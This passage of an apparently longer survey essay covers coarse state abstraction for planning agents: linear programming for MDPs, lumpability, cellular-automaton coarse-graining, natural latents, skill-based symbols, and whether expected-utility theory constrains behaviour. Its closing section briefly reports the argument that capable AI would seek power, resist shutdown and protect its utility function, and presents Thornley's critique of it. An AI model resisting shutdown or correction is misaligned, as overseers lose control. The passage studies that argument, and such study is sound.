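V(edge) ≥ 1 + γ·[0.8·V(edge) + 0.2·V(broken)]

Three states and two actions give three unknowns and six inequalities. The robot's best action in each state is one for which the two sides of the inequality are equal.

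In November 2026 OpenAI solved one of the main open problems about linear programming by finding a strongly polynomial algorithm. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that older polynomial-time methods may need more arithmetic steps when the numbers have more digits, while a strongly polynomial algorithm doesn't. The result carries over to MDPs with listed states, because the linear program's inequalities use the MDP's own probabilities and rewards. Yinyu Ye had already found strongly polynomial methods in 2011 for any fixed discount factor γ, but with the new algorithm the number of steps no longer depends on how close γ is to 1.

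But the work still depends on the number of states. The kitchen with 30 facts has 1.07 billion unknowns, and each additional fact doubles that number. Littman's theorem rules out any method that keeps the work polynomial in the number of facts for every problem. The reduction also fails under partial observation, because the agent must then act on its probabilities for the states, which can be assigned in infinitely many ways. Linear programming therefore works well when an abstraction leaves only a few thousand states and the agent can tell them all apart.

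Huiberts describes another result from the same week that supports the worst-case objection. The simplex method, a popular way to solve linear programs, moves from corner to corner of a many-dimensional shape. OpenAI proved that for some shapes, the number of corners on even the shortest route grows faster than any polynomial. But the smallest shape in the proof has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, and practical software uses tricks such as changing the numbers slightly, which provably keeps the running time polynomial.

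### Giving up the best plan

The philosopher John Pollock thought that agents should stop looking for optimal plans, and the intractability of the search was only one of his reasons. In *Against Optimality*, he first argues that agents can't choose actions one at a time. Suppose a truck can carry a ton of gold and a ton of silver together, but at the risk of breaking its springs. A trip with only the gold is worth 5.5, a trip with only the silver is worth 3.5, and a trip with both is worth 6.5. The overloaded trip is the best single action, but two separate trips are worth 9.

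Comparing plans instead of actions doesn't solve the problem if an agent adopts a plan only when no competing plan has a higher expected value. In Pollock's example, an office robot has to deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering it to office 1 is worth 5, delivering it to office 2 is worth 4, and recharging the battery afterwards is worth 3. The plan "office 2, then recharge" is worth 7, so the robot can't adopt "office 1". But "office 1, then recharge" is worth 8, so it can't adopt "office 2, then recharge" either. As long as the robot has other useful things to do, some competing plan is always better. The robot could avoid this by comparing only complete plans for everything it will ever do, but that is the lifelong decision that Savage called ridiculous.

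Pollock's alternative is "locally global planning". The agent keeps one master plan, which combines everything it has decided to do so far, and changes it only if that would raise the plan's expected value. Starting with an empty plan, the robot adds the delivery to office 2, for a gain of 4, and then recharging, for a gain of 3. If it later considers office 1, it switches to that delivery, for a gain of 1. It never has to determine whether its plan is the best, or whether a best plan exists.

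Pollock's proposal resembles Camara's greedy method, in which the agent also judges each choice in light of earlier ones and ignores later ones. Camara's guarantee that the method achieves at least half the best possible value therefore gives the proposal some support, but only where returns diminish. Suppose instead that tea and a cup cost 1 each, and are worth 5 together but nothing apart. Adding only one of them to the master plan lowers the plan's value by 1, while adding both raises it by 3. The agent has to consider them together, and with 30 things to buy there are over a billion possible sets.

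Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, proposed in the 1950s that people set a standard and take the first option they find that meets it, rather than looking for the best one. He called this satisficing. If one option in ten is good enough and the agent examines them in random order, she will find one after about ten tries on average, whether there are a hundred options or a billion. Camara notes that satisficing can obey the expected-utility axioms, although the utility function that fits the agent's choices may have little to do with what she wants.

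But meeting a high standard can be as hard as finding the best option. If the host insists on pleasing at least 90% of the possible visitors, finding out whether any combination does so can be intractable. Simon answered that people lower their standard when they fail to meet it, so the search eventually ends. The quality of the result then depends on how quickly the host lowers her standard, which she has to decide before she knows what a longer search would have found.

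## Whether objects and motion can be predicted without tracking atoms

All these ways of choosing depend on predictions. An agent that describes a room with a few coarse states still has to know how likely each state is to follow from the others. Any set of atomic-level states counts as a coarse state, but most such sets would be useless. "The cup is on the table" is useful because someone who knows only this can predict fairly well whether the cup will still be there in a minute. The case for coarse states depends on whether similarly predictive states exist for everyday objects, and on whether agents can find them.

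### Groups that predict themselves

Suppose a system moves at random between states, with fixed probabilities. A grouping of its states is lumpable if any two states x and y in the same group have the same total probability of moving into each group G:

Σ P(z|x) = Σ P(z|y)

where both sums run over the states z in G. This is bisimulation without the rewards and the choice of actions.

For example, a cup stands in the middle of a table or near the edge, with its handle pointing left or right, and people keep nudging it. Each row of the probability table shows how likely the cup is to be in each place a minute later.

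| Now | Middle, left | Middle, right | Edge, left | Edge, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, left | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Middle, right | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Edge, left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Edge, right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Grouping the states by position passes the test. The probability of being in the middle a minute later is 0.9 from either of the middle states and 0.2 from either of the edge states, so someone predicting the position can ignore the handle. Grouping by handle fails because a handle that points left will still point left with probability 0.7 if the cup is in the middle, but only 0.5 if it is near the edge. An agent who recorded only the handle would have no single correct probability for this. She could improve her forecasts a little by remembering where the handle pointed earlier, because this is weak evidence of where the cup is.

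The test is very strict for real cups. In classical physics, an atomic-level state has only one possible successor, so a grouping is lumpable only if all the members of each group move into the same group. "Reaching breaks the cup with probability 0.1" can't meet this condition, because some of the states it covers lead to a broken cup and others don't. At best, the probability is right for the mixture of states the agent usually encounters.

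A sliding or falling cup nearly passes even the strict test. Strong bonds hold its atoms in almost fixed positions relative to one another, so two cups with the same 12 numbers in a rigid-body model will move almost identically, even if their atoms vibrate differently. At room temperature, random thermal motion moves a 300-gram cup as a whole at about 10⁻¹⁰ metres a second, roughly the width of an atom each second.

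The grouping stops working when the cup hits the floor. Ceramic breaks when a tiny flaw grows into a crack, so of two cups that land at the same speed and angle, one may shatter and the other survive. Some outcomes are still easy to predict, because nearly all cups survive a one-centimetre drop onto carpet and nearly all break after falling three metres onto stone. For falls in between, the agent needs a probability or a closer look at the cup. Predicting the pattern of shards would take far more detail at any height.

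### Coarse-graining cellular automata

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for self-predicting groupings in simple artificial worlds called elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black or white cells. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the new colour for each of the eight possible colourings of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255. Some rules produce patterns that look random. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, which makes some questions about its future undecidable.

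Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, used the following method:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a projection, which assigns a single colour to each possible block and gives at least two different blocks the same colour.
3. Start from every possible arrangement of three neighbouring blocks, run the automaton for N steps, and note what becomes of the middle block.
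4. Check whether the final colour of the middle block depends only on the starting colours of the three blocks. If it does, these results are the rule of a new, coarser automaton, and one of its steps covers N steps of the original.

Under rule 146, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The resulting patterns look random. If the cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block counts as black only when all three of its cells are black, the coarse automaton follows rule 128, under which a block becomes black only if it and both its neighbours were black. Solid black regions then shrink steadily from their ends, which is easy to predict.

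Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. They failed with the other 16, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their symmetrical versions, but suspect that a search with more computing power would succeed. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the rules have a projection onto two colours, compared with about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-colour automata. The difference arises because a block's behaviour comes from applying one short rule repeatedly.

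Some of the details lost in coarse-graining have no lasting effect. With blocks of six cells, rule 146 has two pairs of blocks whose differences soon die out, so a coarse automaton can use 62 colours instead of 64. Other lost details matter in the full system. Coarse-graining rule 146 into rule 128 hides small changes in the starting row whose effects spread without limit, though they never alter the colour of any block.

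Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic. Each black cell represents a car, which moves one cell to the right whenever the cell ahead is empty. Counting the cars in blocks of two gives a coarse automaton with three colours, which roughly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and jams. An observer can use the coarse automaton to predict how a jam moves without following any particular car.

The total of 240 includes some groupings that predict very little. Rule 110 can be coarse-grained to rule 0, which turns every cell white after one step. The projection makes a block of five cells black only if they alternate white, black, white, black, white. Rule 110 never produces that pattern, so the coarse automaton correctly predicts only that the pattern won't appear. A better example is a 14-colour automaton that, like rule 110, can carry out any computation. One of its coarse versions has four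 colours and cells that never change, and it represents three kinds of lasting structure and nothing else.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* describes an automaton in which each cell contains a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The future of the letters is undecidable in general, but anyone can predict the digits without tracking the letters. Similarly, a person can predict the behavior of a cup next to a laptop without tracking its atoms.

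Many rules have several valid projections, so an observer can choose the one that suits her interests, but only from among these. This limits methods such as Horvitz and Klein's, which group states by their utilities, because an agent may care about a distinction that no manageable grouping can predict, such as which side of a falling cup will crack first.

### Levels that run like software

When a computer adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on the exact state of each electron in its transistors. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) look for natural processes with the same kind of independence. They call a coarse process informationally closed if someone who knows its past could not predict its future better by also learning the detailed process's past.

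A coarse process is computationally closed if the smallest model that predicts it as well as possible is a coarse version of the smallest such model of the detailed process. Each state of such a model, called a causal state, groups together all the pasts that give the same probabilities for what happens next. If the coarse process is computationally closed, a physicist could derive a theory of it by simplifying the detailed theory.

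Rosas and colleagues prove that informational closure implies computational closure whenever the coarse state at each moment depends only on the detailed state at that moment, but the converse is false. They also prove that a process has informationally closed levels exactly when its causal states have a lumpable grouping.

One of their examples is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one of n molecules is chosen at random and, with probability q, moves to the other chamber. If z molecules are in the left chamber, z falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities don't depend on which molecules are in the left chamber. With 40 molecules there are 2⁴⁰ arrangements, about 1.1 trillion, but only 41 possible values of z. Chance still affects how z changes, but someone who knows only z can predict its future values as well as someone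 who knows where every molecule is.

A description can be informationally closed without being useful. If an agent puts every state into a single group, she can always predict which group comes next. A process of pure noise is also closed, because nothing helps to predict it. Rosas and colleagues can identify both cases, since the smallest model of each has only one causal state. But a coarse process can have a model with many causal states and still leave out everything an agent cares about.

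The gas example works because the molecules are interchangeable. In *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, Rosas (2025) proves more generally that if a symmetry of a system leaves all its transition probabilities unchanged, then grouping the states that the symmetry maps to one another gives an informationally closed level. In the nudged cup example, swapping left and right is such a symmetry, and it produces the grouping by position. Rosas also trained networks of 400 artificial neurons to recall the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Groupings based on the symmetries predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than random groupings of the same size.

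Exact symmetries help less with a real cup. Swapping two oxygen atoms makes no difference, but an agent that ignored all such swaps would still need a list of 9×10²⁴ positions. The agent can replace this list with 12 numbers only because ceramic is stiff, and the resulting grouping is only approximately closed. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats closure as a matter of degree. It measures both how well the coarse description reproduces its own changes and how well a coarse state can stand in for the detailed states it covers. "Broken" scores poorly on the second measure because it covers so many patterns of shards.

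Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is hard to apply to data from large systems, because even the smallest models can be large. Their examples are idealised gases, magnets and networks whose rules they know exactly. These examples prove that self-contained levels can exist, but the evidence that kitchens have them comes mostly from everyday experience and the success of ordinary mechanics.

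### Concepts that two agents can share

A person and a robot might predict the same cup equally well but describe it in different terms. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains enough information to work out the value of one of her own concepts. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, and each explains them with a latent variable. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

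- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

For example, X₁ could be the arrangement of a cup's atoms now and X₂ their arrangement in an hour. The cup's shape approximately meets both conditions. Either arrangement is enough to determine the shape, and once the shape is known, the atoms' current vibrations provide almost no information about how they will be vibrating in an hour.

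Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's also meets the mediation condition, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. Bob's latent must contain any information that X₁ and X₂ share, which includes Alice's latent because she can read it from either observation. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially meets the mediation condition. Alice can therefore be sure that Bob's latent determines hers only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it.

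The theorem still holds when the conditions are only approximately true. Bob's uncertainty about Alice's latent is then at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy, all measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In one example, Carol starts with no idea of a coin's bias. She tosses it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The two batches usually give the same answer, but may differ when the coin is nearly fair. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the answer from the first, which is the redundancy error. The mediation error is zero because the batches are independent once the bias is known. Someone who knows the bias is therefore uncertain about Carol's first answer by at most 0 + 2·0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

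The bound gets worse as the number of observations grows, so for 1,000 rolls of a loaded die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 as one observation and the last 500 as the other.

Their theorem doesn't guarantee that natural latents exist. For example, the heights of two sisters are related, but neither height alone reveals everything the two have in common. Alice and Bob must also agree on what counts as X₁ and X₂. Wentworth's idea that cups are statistical clusters has the same problem, because the clusters depend on which features the agent compares. The theorem also doesn't help the woman who wants her grandmother's cup. If two cups look exactly alike, seeing one doesn't reveal who owned it, so the variable she cares about fails the redundancy condition.

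Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a few examples, which would be hard if they had not already picked out most of the things that words refer to. This is good evidence that people converge on similar concepts, but weaker evidence for natural latents, because the babies' similar brains might also explain the convergence.

### The cost of finding a good grouping

An agent can't find a good grouping of states by trying them all. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, ten in 115,975, and 20 in about 52 trillion. Israeli and Goldenfeld had the same difficulty with projections. They could check all 65,534 non-trivial projections of four-cell blocks onto two colours, but five-cell blocks have about 4.3 billion.

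An agent can avoid this search if the grouping must be exact, because the splitting procedure for bisimulation always ends with the same coarsest grouping. In 2003, Salem Derisavi, Holger Hermanns and William Sanders showed how to find it in time proportional to m·log n, for n states with m transitions between them.

Finding the smallest approximate grouping is much harder. Suppose three cups break with probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 when someone wipes the table, and an agent ignores differences of up to 0.01. She can group the second cup with the first or the third, but she can't group all three. Her choice also changes the groups that other states can move into, and so affects which of those states count as similar. Eyal Even-Dar and Yishay Mansour proved in 2003 that finding the smallest approximately equivalent version of an MDP is NP-hard, even when the agent has a full list of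 its states. Judy Goldsmith and Robert Sloan showed in 2000 that if she has only a compact description, even checking a proposed grouping is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

An agent rarely needs the smallest grouping, and one with twice as many groups as necessary may be good enough, so these results are less discouraging than they sound. The bigger problem is that even the fast exact algorithm starts from a list of states and their transitions. Nobody has such a list for the atoms of a cup, so she needs a way to find groups without one.

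### Symbols from skills

George Konidaris, Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez proposed one in 2014. They assumed that a robot already has some skills, such as grasping a cup or opening a cupboard, and asked which symbols it needs to plan with them. For each skill o, let Pre(o) be the set of physical states from which the skill works, and let Im(S, o) be the set of states it can lead to from a set S. Starting in S, the robot can use skill o₁ and then skill o₂ exactly when

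S ⊆ Pre(o₁) and Im(S, o₁) ⊆ Pre(o₂)

The robot therefore needs only symbols that represent these sets. If it can grasp a cup and put it on a shelf, it needs a symbol for whether it can grasp the cup, but none for the cup's colour. If it then learns to pour, it also needs a symbol for whether the cup is upright. Konidaris (2015) writes in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* that the skills determine the representation, so a robot that learns new skills needs a new representation. The robot can repeat the process by building more complex skills from the new symbols and then deriving more abstract symbols from those skills.

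Konidaris and colleagues tried the method in the Playroom, a simulated room where an agent with an eye, a hand and a marker plays with toys including a ball, a bell and a monkey. The positions of the agent and the movable objects vary continuously, so the agent can't list every state. The researchers derived a symbolic description from the agent's skills, and an ordinary planner solved the resulting problem in milliseconds.

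This answers part of the sceptics' complaint about motion. On(cup, table) can leave out how an arm moves because the skill can use continuous measurements and correct its own errors during the movement. The symbols only have to be accurate when one skill ends and the next begins. However, somebody must supply or train good skills for this to work.

The description is simplest if a skill always ends in the same set of states, wherever it started. This condition can easily fail. A robot that has grasped a cup by the rim may be able to carry it but not pour from it, so "holding the cup" covers states that differ in what the robot can do next. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) avoids relying on the condition by starting instead from known symbols and learning skills that make them true.

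### Plans that no arm can carry out

The blocks world shows how a reasonable-looking abstraction can fail. In the standard model, a robot with an empty gripper can pick up any block that has nothing on top of it. Srivastava's *Safe Goal-Directed Autonomy and the Need for Sound Abstractions* describes a table crowded with unstacked blocks and a robot that has to grasp blocks from the side. The model implies that the robot can pick up every block, but the gripper can't reach most of them without hitting others. Srivastava calls such an abstraction unsound because it leads to false conclusions. The model would be sound if the gripper were infinitely thin or were a magnet hanging from a high ceiling.

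This is a failure of lumpability. Even when a block has nothing on top of it, whether the robot can reach it depends on where the robot put the other blocks earlier, which the symbols don't record. An agent that used this model to calculate expected utility might assign a probability near 1 to a plan with no chance of success, and thinking more carefully about its utilities would not correct the error.

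Srivastava, Russell and Pinto, in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, prove that designers can safely drop a fact if no action depends on it. In a deterministic world, the simplified model remains deterministic and needs no memory of earlier actions. By this standard, designers can usually drop a cup's colour but not whether a block is in the gripper. Without the gripper fact, the model allows "put down" to leave the block where it was, even straight after the robot has picked it up.

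Adding probabilities doesn't easily fix the model, because the designers would have to work out every possible result of a movement, including every combination of objects the arm might knock over. With 20 loose objects, each movement has 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Srivastava notes that modelling everything in sub-atomic detail would make planning even slower.

Srivastava and colleagues propose marking the places where the model is incomplete. The description of "put down" would include a note that the action may create obstructions, without listing them. The planner produces a plan, and a separate program checks the geometry. If the program finds that block 2 is in the way of block 1, the planner adds that fact and tries again. Checking plans in this way is now standard in task and motion planning, which combines a search over symbols with a search over movements. *Behavior Generation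 for the Real World* (2026) explains that when no feasible movement exists for a planned action, the system has to revise its plan. The robot can therefore plan without representing atoms, using geometric detail only for the actions it is considering.

### Learning the symbols

Designers still choose many of these symbols by hand, but recent systems learn them. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) learns from raw demonstrations of a task both a set of symbols for planning and the skills that carry out each step. *PDDL-ART* (2026) also starts from demonstrations and uses vision-language models, which process images and text, to produce descriptions in the standard language of symbolic planners.

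Learned symbols can be hard to interpret or unreliable. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) discusses two earlier systems with these problems. IVNTR invents its own symbols and trains neural networks to recognise when they apply, but its developers found it hard to tell what the symbols meant physically. VisualPredicator writes each symbol as a short program that queries a vision-language model. People can read the programs, but the model can give unreliable answers to logically complex questions. The paper proposes breaking these into simpler questions and combining the model's confidence in each answer. For example, the question of whether a cup is ready to lift could be split into whether it is upright, whether its handle is free and whether anything is resting on it.

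A robot also needs to know how its skills will change the symbols. *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (2026) introduces skills that predict both their own movements and the symbolic facts likely to hold as the skills run. It leaves for future work the richer abstractions that would make long sequences of skills reliable.

These systems avoid the hardness results by learning from examples instead of listing states, and they don't look for the smallest possible grouping. But they lack the guarantee that exact methods provide. A robot that has learned the symbol "I can grasp the cup" from demonstrations on tidy tables may wrongly apply it to a cup at the back of a crowded shelf, and the mistake will show up only when the robot checks the geometry or knocks something over.

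## Whether expected utility still rules anything out once outcomes are coarse

A symbol such as "I can grasp the cup" treats countless physical situations as one. Agents need such groupings to make predictions. Expected-utility theory also can't rule out any behaviour without them, because if outcomes are atomic-level states, every behaviour maximises some utility function.

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo describes a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. She has spent $150 to end up where she could have stayed for nothing, and Yudkowsky uses her as an example of incoherent preferences. Let F, J and B be the utilities of being in the three cities, and let c be the value of $50 to her. If she makes each trip for the sake of where it takes her, then

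J − c ≥ F, B − c ≥ J and F − c ≥ B

Adding the three inequalities gives −3c ≥ 0, so no utility function over the cities fits her choices unless money has zero or negative value to her.

But she returns to a slightly different state. She is a few hours older, she remembers the journey, and the sun has moved. If the San Francisco she returns to is a separate outcome, F′, the contradiction disappears. With c = 1, the utilities F = 0, J = 2, B = 4 and F′ = 6 fit all three payments. At the atomic level no state ever recurs, so a new outcome is always available to explain the latest choice.

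How much expected utility rules out depends on how finely outcomes are distinguished. Suppose an agent chooses once from every pair of ten outcomes. There are 45 pairs and 2⁴⁵ possible patterns of choice, about 35 trillion. Only 3.6 million of these, about one in ten million, fit a ranking from best to worst, so the theory rules out almost all of them. Now suppose each outcome counts as a different one depending on what else was on offer. The ten outcomes become 90, each appears in only one choice, and all 35 trillion patterns fit a ranking.

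Expected-utility theory rules out nothing when states are described at the atomic level, but a great deal when outcomes are coarse. To use coarse outcomes, however, somebody has to decide which differences count, and the axioms don't settle that, just as Savage had no criteria for choosing a small world.

People usually decide by habit which details count as part of an outcome. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, most observers would call her inconsistent, even though she now remembers refusing the first offer. People don't normally count the exact pattern of static on a television as part of an outcome either, but as Ngo points out, no axiom rules out an agent that cares enormously about the static. Small differences in memory can also matter. A person who walks down a dead-end street and back is where she started, but she has learned not to go that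 way again.

### Momentary states and whole histories

Even with coarse outcomes, expected utility rules out no behaviour if an outcome can be a whole history. The sequence "San Francisco, San Jose, Berkeley, San Francisco" is as coarse as the cities in it, and the traveller may like it better than staying at home. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) recounts an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that every agent's behaviour can be explained in this way. For any rule of behaviour, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent follows the rule throughout and 0 to every other history. Following the rule then has an expected utility of 1 whatever happens in the world, and no other behaviour can do better. Even a robot that only lies on the floor and twitches maximises a utility function of this kind.

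Allowing only utility functions over momentary states would stop the traveller's route from mattering in itself, but it would also exclude goals that concern histories, such as playing a song in full or, in another of Ngo's examples, writing a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. One can't tell from any momentary state whether the writer has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Ngo knows of no theorem that requires an agent's utility function to be over states or to stay the same over time. The traveller might have changed her mind on the way, although Ngo expects a very capable AI to protect its utility function from change.

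At the atomic level, the remedy may not work. If the laws of physics are reversible, a complete state of the universe determines everything that came before it, including who read the book. A utility function over such states could then reward any history. Ngo sets this possibility aside, arguing that expectations about AI shouldn't depend on such low-level physics.

If each coarse state includes a limited record, such as "somebody has read the book every year so far", a utility function can represent the author's goal without the states having to distinguish every possible history. But each added record is another decision about which differences count, and a record of the cities visited so far would make the traveller's trip coherent again.

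Ngo concludes that "coherent" can only mean coherent with respect to the features people consider important, and prefers to ask whether an agent is goal-directed, an openly subjective notion. Ngo later lost confidence in the essay's exact definitions of coherence, but not in its main argument.

### Differences that justify a preference

The philosopher John Broome had examined the same dilemma in the early 1990s. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, sets out Broome's example of a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and sit at home. (Turning them down for Rome seems cultured to him.)

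Maurice's preferences go in a circle, but his reasons make sense. Splitting "home" into two outcomes removes the circle. He then ranks home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice.

But anybody can redescribe outcomes this way. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. He can defend these preferences by claiming that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes.

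Broome used this problem against followers of David Hume in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). In that paper, a Humean is someone who believes that no single preference can be irrational, and a moderate Humean also believes that some combinations of preferences are irrational. If people can redescribe any combination until it is consistent, the moderate can't call any of them irrational.

Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier, and ties it to whether one outcome is better or worse than the other. Cowardice makes an evening at home worse, so Maurice may count a cowardly evening at home and an ordinary one as different outcomes. The name of the share that Herb turned down doesn't affect what his Fiat shares are worth, so he may not use it to distinguish outcomes.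 By the same test, the traveller could cite an enjoyable day out as a justifier, but not the movement of the sun.

This does let the theory rule out some preferences. But it requires a separate theory of which preferences are reasonable, and many people like expected utility because it lets them judge whether someone's choices are consistent without judging her tastes. Filipović adds that the test is hard to apply. Suppose Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home because at home he would spend the evening watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly makes the evening worse in the relevant sense, we have to know whether Maurice can reasonably treat it as a different evening, which the test was supposed to settle.

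So Broome still faces the dilemma. He accepts coarse outcomes and uses a theory of good reasons to choose them. This is a defensible way to advise people, but it is much less useful for predicting what a machine will do, since a machine could have preferences about television static without any justification.

Other philosophers leave the choice of description to the agent. James Dreier proposes a test that includes preferences between options nobody could choose between. To be consistent, Maurice must also prefer staying home without cowardice to mountaineering, even though refusing the mountains to stay home is what makes him a coward. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, argues that this test is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a description of the outcomes must include everything that matters to the agent before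 anyone applies the axioms. Judging whether a description is legitimate would then require a different theory.

Filipović replies that Herb passes both tests, because he really cares what Fiat is offered alongside and can easily have the hypothetical preferences. The objection also affects Horvitz and Klein's method of grouping states by their utilities. The method is a good way to simplify a decision, but it can't be used to check whether the agent's preferences are consistent, because Herb's own utilities would put the two kinds of Fiat shares in different groups.

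Filipović suggests leaving the outcomes as they are and accepting that even transitivity is required only in some areas of life. Trade is plausibly one of them, because a dollar is normally worth the same to its owner however she got it. A trader who pays for a series of swaps that returns her to the goods she started with has therefore lost something by her own standards. Someone who changes her weekend plans several times and returns to the original one may not have lost anything by her own standards.

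### Simple goals and the agent's own concepts

Another reply is to allow utility functions over histories but consider only simple ones, which might still predict behaviour. In chess, "win the game" is a very short description of a goal, but it helps to predict a good player's moves in positions nobody has seen before. By contrast, a utility function that rewards one arbitrary list of 1,000 yes-or-no choices takes about 1,000 bits to write down and predicts nothing except the list. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 100 bits. If each described a utility function with a single best list of choices, together they would account for fewer than one in 2⁹⁰⁰ of the possible lists. The claim that an agent maximises a simple utility function would then rule out almost all of them.

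But simplicity doesn't exclude behaviour that is simple and pointless. If an agent always takes the option labelled "A", the matching utility function is hardly longer than the rule itself. Simplicity also depends on vocabulary. Fodor's fridgeons would be simple in a language that had a word for them, so choosing a language already means choosing many of the differences that count.

The agent's own concepts seem a natural language for describing outcomes. Readers of *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) debated whether using them is possible. Ngo argued there that the missing step is an explanation of what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility, and compared utility to the "health points" of characters in computer games. A character dies when its points fall to zero, and one could prove theorems about games in which more points are always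 better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points or that the theorems apply to them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, used the same comparison to argue the opposite. He imagined a proof that the best way for doctors to decide whom to treat first was to give each patient a number of points and subtract similar amounts for similar injuries, so that anyone shot in the thigh would lose five. He argued that this would greatly advance our understanding of health, even if the proof took ideas such as "damage" and "similar" for granted.

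Ngo agreed that such a system would be welcome if it helped doctors set priorities, and thought economists use utility in much the same way. But an engineer who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells, tissues or metabolism. In Ngo's view, people who reason about the design of advanced AI in terms of utilities make a similar mistake, because they neglect the concepts, instincts and desires that make up goals.

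The researcher Adam Shimi thought utility functions could still be useful with the right restrictions. In his view, the functions need not use the agent's own concepts, as long as the analyst groups states according to plausible assumptions about how the agent thinks. Ngo replied that symbolic AI had tried to turn internal concepts into mathematics and had failed badly, though he admitted the analogy was loose. Shimi expected the task to be easier for someone who only wants to understand an agent's behaviour than for someone trying to build a more capable agent.

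Kokotajlo's example supports using utility once people have agreed on which outcomes are similar. The doctors' points would be useful because medicine already has reliable categories of injury. Ngo's liver example shows that the points can't supply those categories. An analyst who wants to predict an unfamiliar AI has to discover its categories first, and she can't derive them from any theorem about expected utility.

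### The argument that capable AI must maximise expected utility

Much of this debate concerns an argument that advanced AI would maximise expected utility. Its premises are that an agent which doesn't do so will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, giving up something it values and getting nothing in return, and that a capable AI would avoid such strategies. People often infer from the conclusion that such an AI would seek power and resist being shut down.

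Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, finds that none of the theorems cited for the first premise establishes it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey specify which preferences a utility function can represent, but don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not her preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

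Completeness is the most doubtful of these assumptions. Thornley gives the example of someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg once a dollar was added to it. If she still has no preference, she has a preferential gap, which violates completeness. Such an agent seems open to a money pump, a series of trades that loses her money and gives her nothing in return. She could give up the egg and a dollar for a choice between the album and the egg alone, then pick the egg, leaving her a dollar worse off.

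Her preferences don't force her to do this. She can follow a policy of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Under this policy, she takes the album after giving up the egg and the dollar. Thornley shows that the policy protects her from every money pump for completeness. It also never requires her to act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can plan ahead.

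Yudkowsky replies that an agent with no preference between two goods has no reason to object to a swap, so a clever trader can always swap them in whichever direction completes the pump. But an agent with no reason to object to a single swap doesn't have to accept all of them. Critics also ask how following the policy differs from acquiring a preference for the album over the egg. One difference is that the policy applies only after she has turned down the egg and the dollar, so if someone offers her just the egg or the album tomorrow, she can take either.

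The money pump also depends on how she divides up the outcomes. She has lost a dollar for nothing only if passing up the album along the way doesn't make the egg worth more to her. If she counts that history as part of the outcome, "the egg, after a chance at the album" is a new outcome, which she may value more than the egg and a dollar.

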